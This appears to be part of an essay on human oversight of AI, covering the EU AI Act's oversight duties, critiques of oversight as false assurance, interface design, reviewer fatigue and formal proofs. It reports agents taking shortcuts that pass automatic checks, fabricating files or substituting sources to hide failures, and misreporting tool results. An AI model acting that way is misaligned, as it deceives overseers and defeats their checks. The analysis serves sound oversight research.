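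Neither article specifies what share of failures overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure the share they do catch. Awareness of automation bias may also do little to help overseers notice silent failures. Skitka's lessons on automation errors, for example, did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with some of the delays in detecting incidents in 2026. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months, by which time a deployer that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

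Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4 percent. If both misjudge the same blurred images, they could both confirm up to 20 percent. In Wolfe's baggage experiments, a second searcher helped little because the two searchers tended to make the same mistakes.

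In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

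The details are still unsettled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) postponed guidance on how to meet the requirements. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October.

### The objection that oversight gives false assurance

A legal duty to oversee an AI system could make it look safer than it is. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency could avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Others relied on a person's discretion or called for "meaningful" oversight. None defined "meaningful", but overseers were generally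 supposed to understand the algorithm, be free to override it and weigh other information.

Green argues that people can't reliably oversee automated systems. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

Green also claims that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and blame frontline staff for the results. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, if they also used their own discretion. Green thinks the court should have examined the quality of the scores instead. If people often need to override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using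 it.

The experiments with doctors, teachers and programmers support the claim that people are unreliable overseers, but not that they are useless. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms has weaker support because it rests on individual cases rather than a comparison of agencies with and without such rules.

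In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh extend the objection to AI agents. They argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval requests but not the knowledge to use them well. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

Their fieldwork took place in a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

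The same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer with other data. If five flies move at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 millimetres a second, their average speed is 14. An agent that picked the middle fly would get the average right, but one that picked the fastest would overestimate it by 29 percent.

Another task was to label each moment when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. These cases show how silent failures arise, but Passi and Singh do not report how often agents made either mistake.

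*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes how poor oversight could also make future models harder to oversee. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train on them. If tired users approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training could produce more such summaries and even less careful review. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility and does not measure it.

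### Specifying what the overseer must do

Critics and supporters of human oversight agree that putting a person in the process is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a UK parliamentary committee that reached this conclusion in September. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

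In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for oversight to work. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must be able to detect it, interpret it correctly and intervene. There must also be an intervention that would help. These conditions closely match the four stages from evidence to action, so each one marks a point where an operator could miss a silent failure.

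*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an effective overseer needs the motivation to do the job properly and self-control, which fatigue can undermine.

Suppose a bank's AI rejects 200 loan applications a day and the bank must have someone oversee it. The table contrasts a vague duty with a specific one.

| | Vague duty | Specific duty |
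|---|---|---|
| Goal | Review the AI's rejections | Find cases where the AI misread the applicant's income |
| Information | The AI's summary | The applicant's original payslips |
| Time | Whatever the shift allows | Ten minutes per application |
| Authority | Raise concerns with a manager | Reverse a rejection, and suspend the system after three similar errors |

Once the bank specifies how much time each review requires, it can see that one person can check only 48 applications in an eight-hour day. Checking all 200 would take five people. The bank could hire them, check a random sample, or admit that nobody reviews most rejections. Under the vague duty, it could claim that one person reviewed all 200.

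Gaube and colleagues turned their conditions for human oversight into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. Something similar happened on the Marco Polo, where the departing officer assumed that his replacement knew about the lost GPS signal. The template can expose gaps in a plan, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether overseers then caught more errors.

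Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible, which brings them closer to Green than the titles of their papers suggest. Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A specific duty makes such evidence easier to collect. For example, the bank could plant 29 misread incomes among the applications. A reviewer who finds them all probably detects more than 90 percent of such errors.

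### Interfaces that support judgement

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on any part of an agent's output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. In a small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a similar feature did not help people find more errors, probably because such a feature leads users back to the agent's own account.

The biology laboratory used a more independent cue. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a researcher plotted the positions of both. If the two lines had risen and fallen together, he would have seen at a glance that the data were wrong. The check relied on his own knowledge of how flies walk rather than on the agent's report. It would not reveal labels that were off by one frame, because the legs would still alternate.

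Mitchell and colleagues list many other features. An interface could ask users what assumption their approval depends on, or group related changes so users can judge them together. Automated checks could handle whatever needs no judgement, leaving fewer approval requests to read. They also suggest having users record their own view first, though this did not help people catch the failing heart-sound AI.

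An employer could also monitor the reviewers. If their review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if they miss errors planted to test them, they may need a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Measures tend to become less informative once people have a reason to improve their scores. For example, a reviewer who must spend five minutes on each case can leave it open for that long without reading it.

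### Practice and rotation against loss of skill

Even a well-designed interface depends on an operator who knows the work. The colonoscopy study suggests, but does not prove, that doctors' skill can decline once they use AI routinely. People who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge feared the same for the generation of operators who came after those with manual experience.

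Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also recommend breaks and splitting long periods of oversight into shifts among several people. Mackworth's experiments directly support breaks, but they concerned attention, which recovers in half an hour. It is much less clear how much unaided practice a radiologist or programmer needs to keep a skill.

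Radiologists who work without AI to stay in practice may also miss more cancers. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, they would find about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women than they would with AI. Practising on old images with known outcomes would avoid this and also show whether each radiologist's skill was declining.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from approving the output. A company can do this by separating the overseer's role from that of the person who benefits, and by dropping targets that reward speed. But someone who asks an agent to book a holiday is inevitably both the overseer and the person who wants the task finished.

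### Monitoring across many cases

Some failures become visible only across many cases, so Gaube and colleagues propose several levels of oversight. A radiologist might correct a single report, while developers look for changes in the AI's performance over weeks and compliance officers check that the hospital meets its legal duties. Anyone who notices a problem they can't fix should be able to pass it to another level.

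Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, and each hospital that uses it carefully audits 100 cases a month. A hospital would expect its monthly audit to find two errors instead of one, but even without the change, there is about a 26 percent chance of finding two or more. A developer that combined the audits of 50 hospitals would expect the total to rise from 50 errors to 100, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

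Combining audits works only if they use independent evidence. If every hospital compares the AI's diagnosis with the AI's own explanation, combining 5,000 audits repeats the same mistake. An overall rate can also look steady while errors increase for a small group of patients. This monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected many cases, so it can't replace a check before an irreversible action.

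Article 26 already requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, inform providers. Passi and Singh would go further and have deployers insist on access to relevant logs and the right to an independent investigation before they adopt an agent. Passi and Singh would also count a correct answer reached by an unsound method as an incident, which would include the single-fly case.

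### Whether capability makes failures harder to notice

One argument is that better models make fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Passi and Singh assert that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, but they do not measure this. The evidence for the argument comes mainly from the baggage and mammogram studies.

Operators can miss a larger share of errors without missing more errors in total. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's 2005 baggage-screening experiment to 10,000 pieces of AI work.

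| AI's error rate | Errors in 10,000 | Share the reviewer misses | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The reviewer gets worse as the AI improves, but fewer errors get through. An AI with an error rate below 1.6 percent would let through fewer errors without a reviewer than the AI with a 10 percent error rate does with one. The danger is that people will give a better model more work and more power. At a 1 percent error rate, the harm from missed errors would return to its earlier level if people used the AI about five times as much, or if each missed error did five times the damage.

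The work may also exceed the reviewer's expertise. Less experienced people caught fewer errors in *Looks Fine to Me* and in the mammogram experiment, but less experienced programmers did not catch fewer errors when judging assertions. These studies compared reviewers rather than models, so they support the premise only indirectly. A direct test would give the same reviewers work from increasingly capable models, with errors of known difficulty.

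The evidence about the volume of output is clearer. Passi and Singh describe researchers asking a system of five agents which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, so one person could review about 16 such answers in a working day. A faster model would produce more answers but would not help the person read them. The reviewer could read a sample or rely on a summary, but a summary by the agent might omit the mistake.

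### Whether better models make checking easier

Greater capability could also make oversight easier, for example by reducing the number of errors, but models do not necessarily improve in every respect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made "tool hallucination" worse. A model with this fault might invent a tool, use a real one incorrectly or misreport its result. An operator who saw better reasoning could therefore reasonably but wrongly expect better reports.

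Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated that better training will eventually align models with human intentions well enough to make oversight unnecessary, as some people expect. They add that training on users' preferences can reward fluent, agreeable answers over correct ones. Their argument is strongest for models trained on quick approvals and weaker where developers can train on results they have checked independently.

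A more capable model might also supply better evidence, such as the exact source passage that supports each claim. This helped people in Jain and colleagues' main experiment, but not after they had more practice. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. Evidence from an agent is therefore most useful when the operator can open the original source or repeat the test.

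Formal proofs go furthest in this direction. They are written so that a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed logical rules. Finding a proof might take the AI great skill, but the checker can reject an invalid step without that skill, however confident the AI sounds. The check depends little on the proof's length or the reviewer's expertise, so it addresses the arguments about volume and expertise better than any summary could.

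The checker shows that the stated conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the conclusion and assumptions describe what they want. That can be difficult even when the statement is short. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. Many tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, also can't be stated precisely enough for a proof.

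The billing program from *Looks Fine to Me* ignored refunds. Suppose an AI proves that the program always returns the sum of a member's approved charges. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, but a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would still be billed $40. To find the error, someone would have to read the one-line statement the AI proved and notice that it leaves out refunds.
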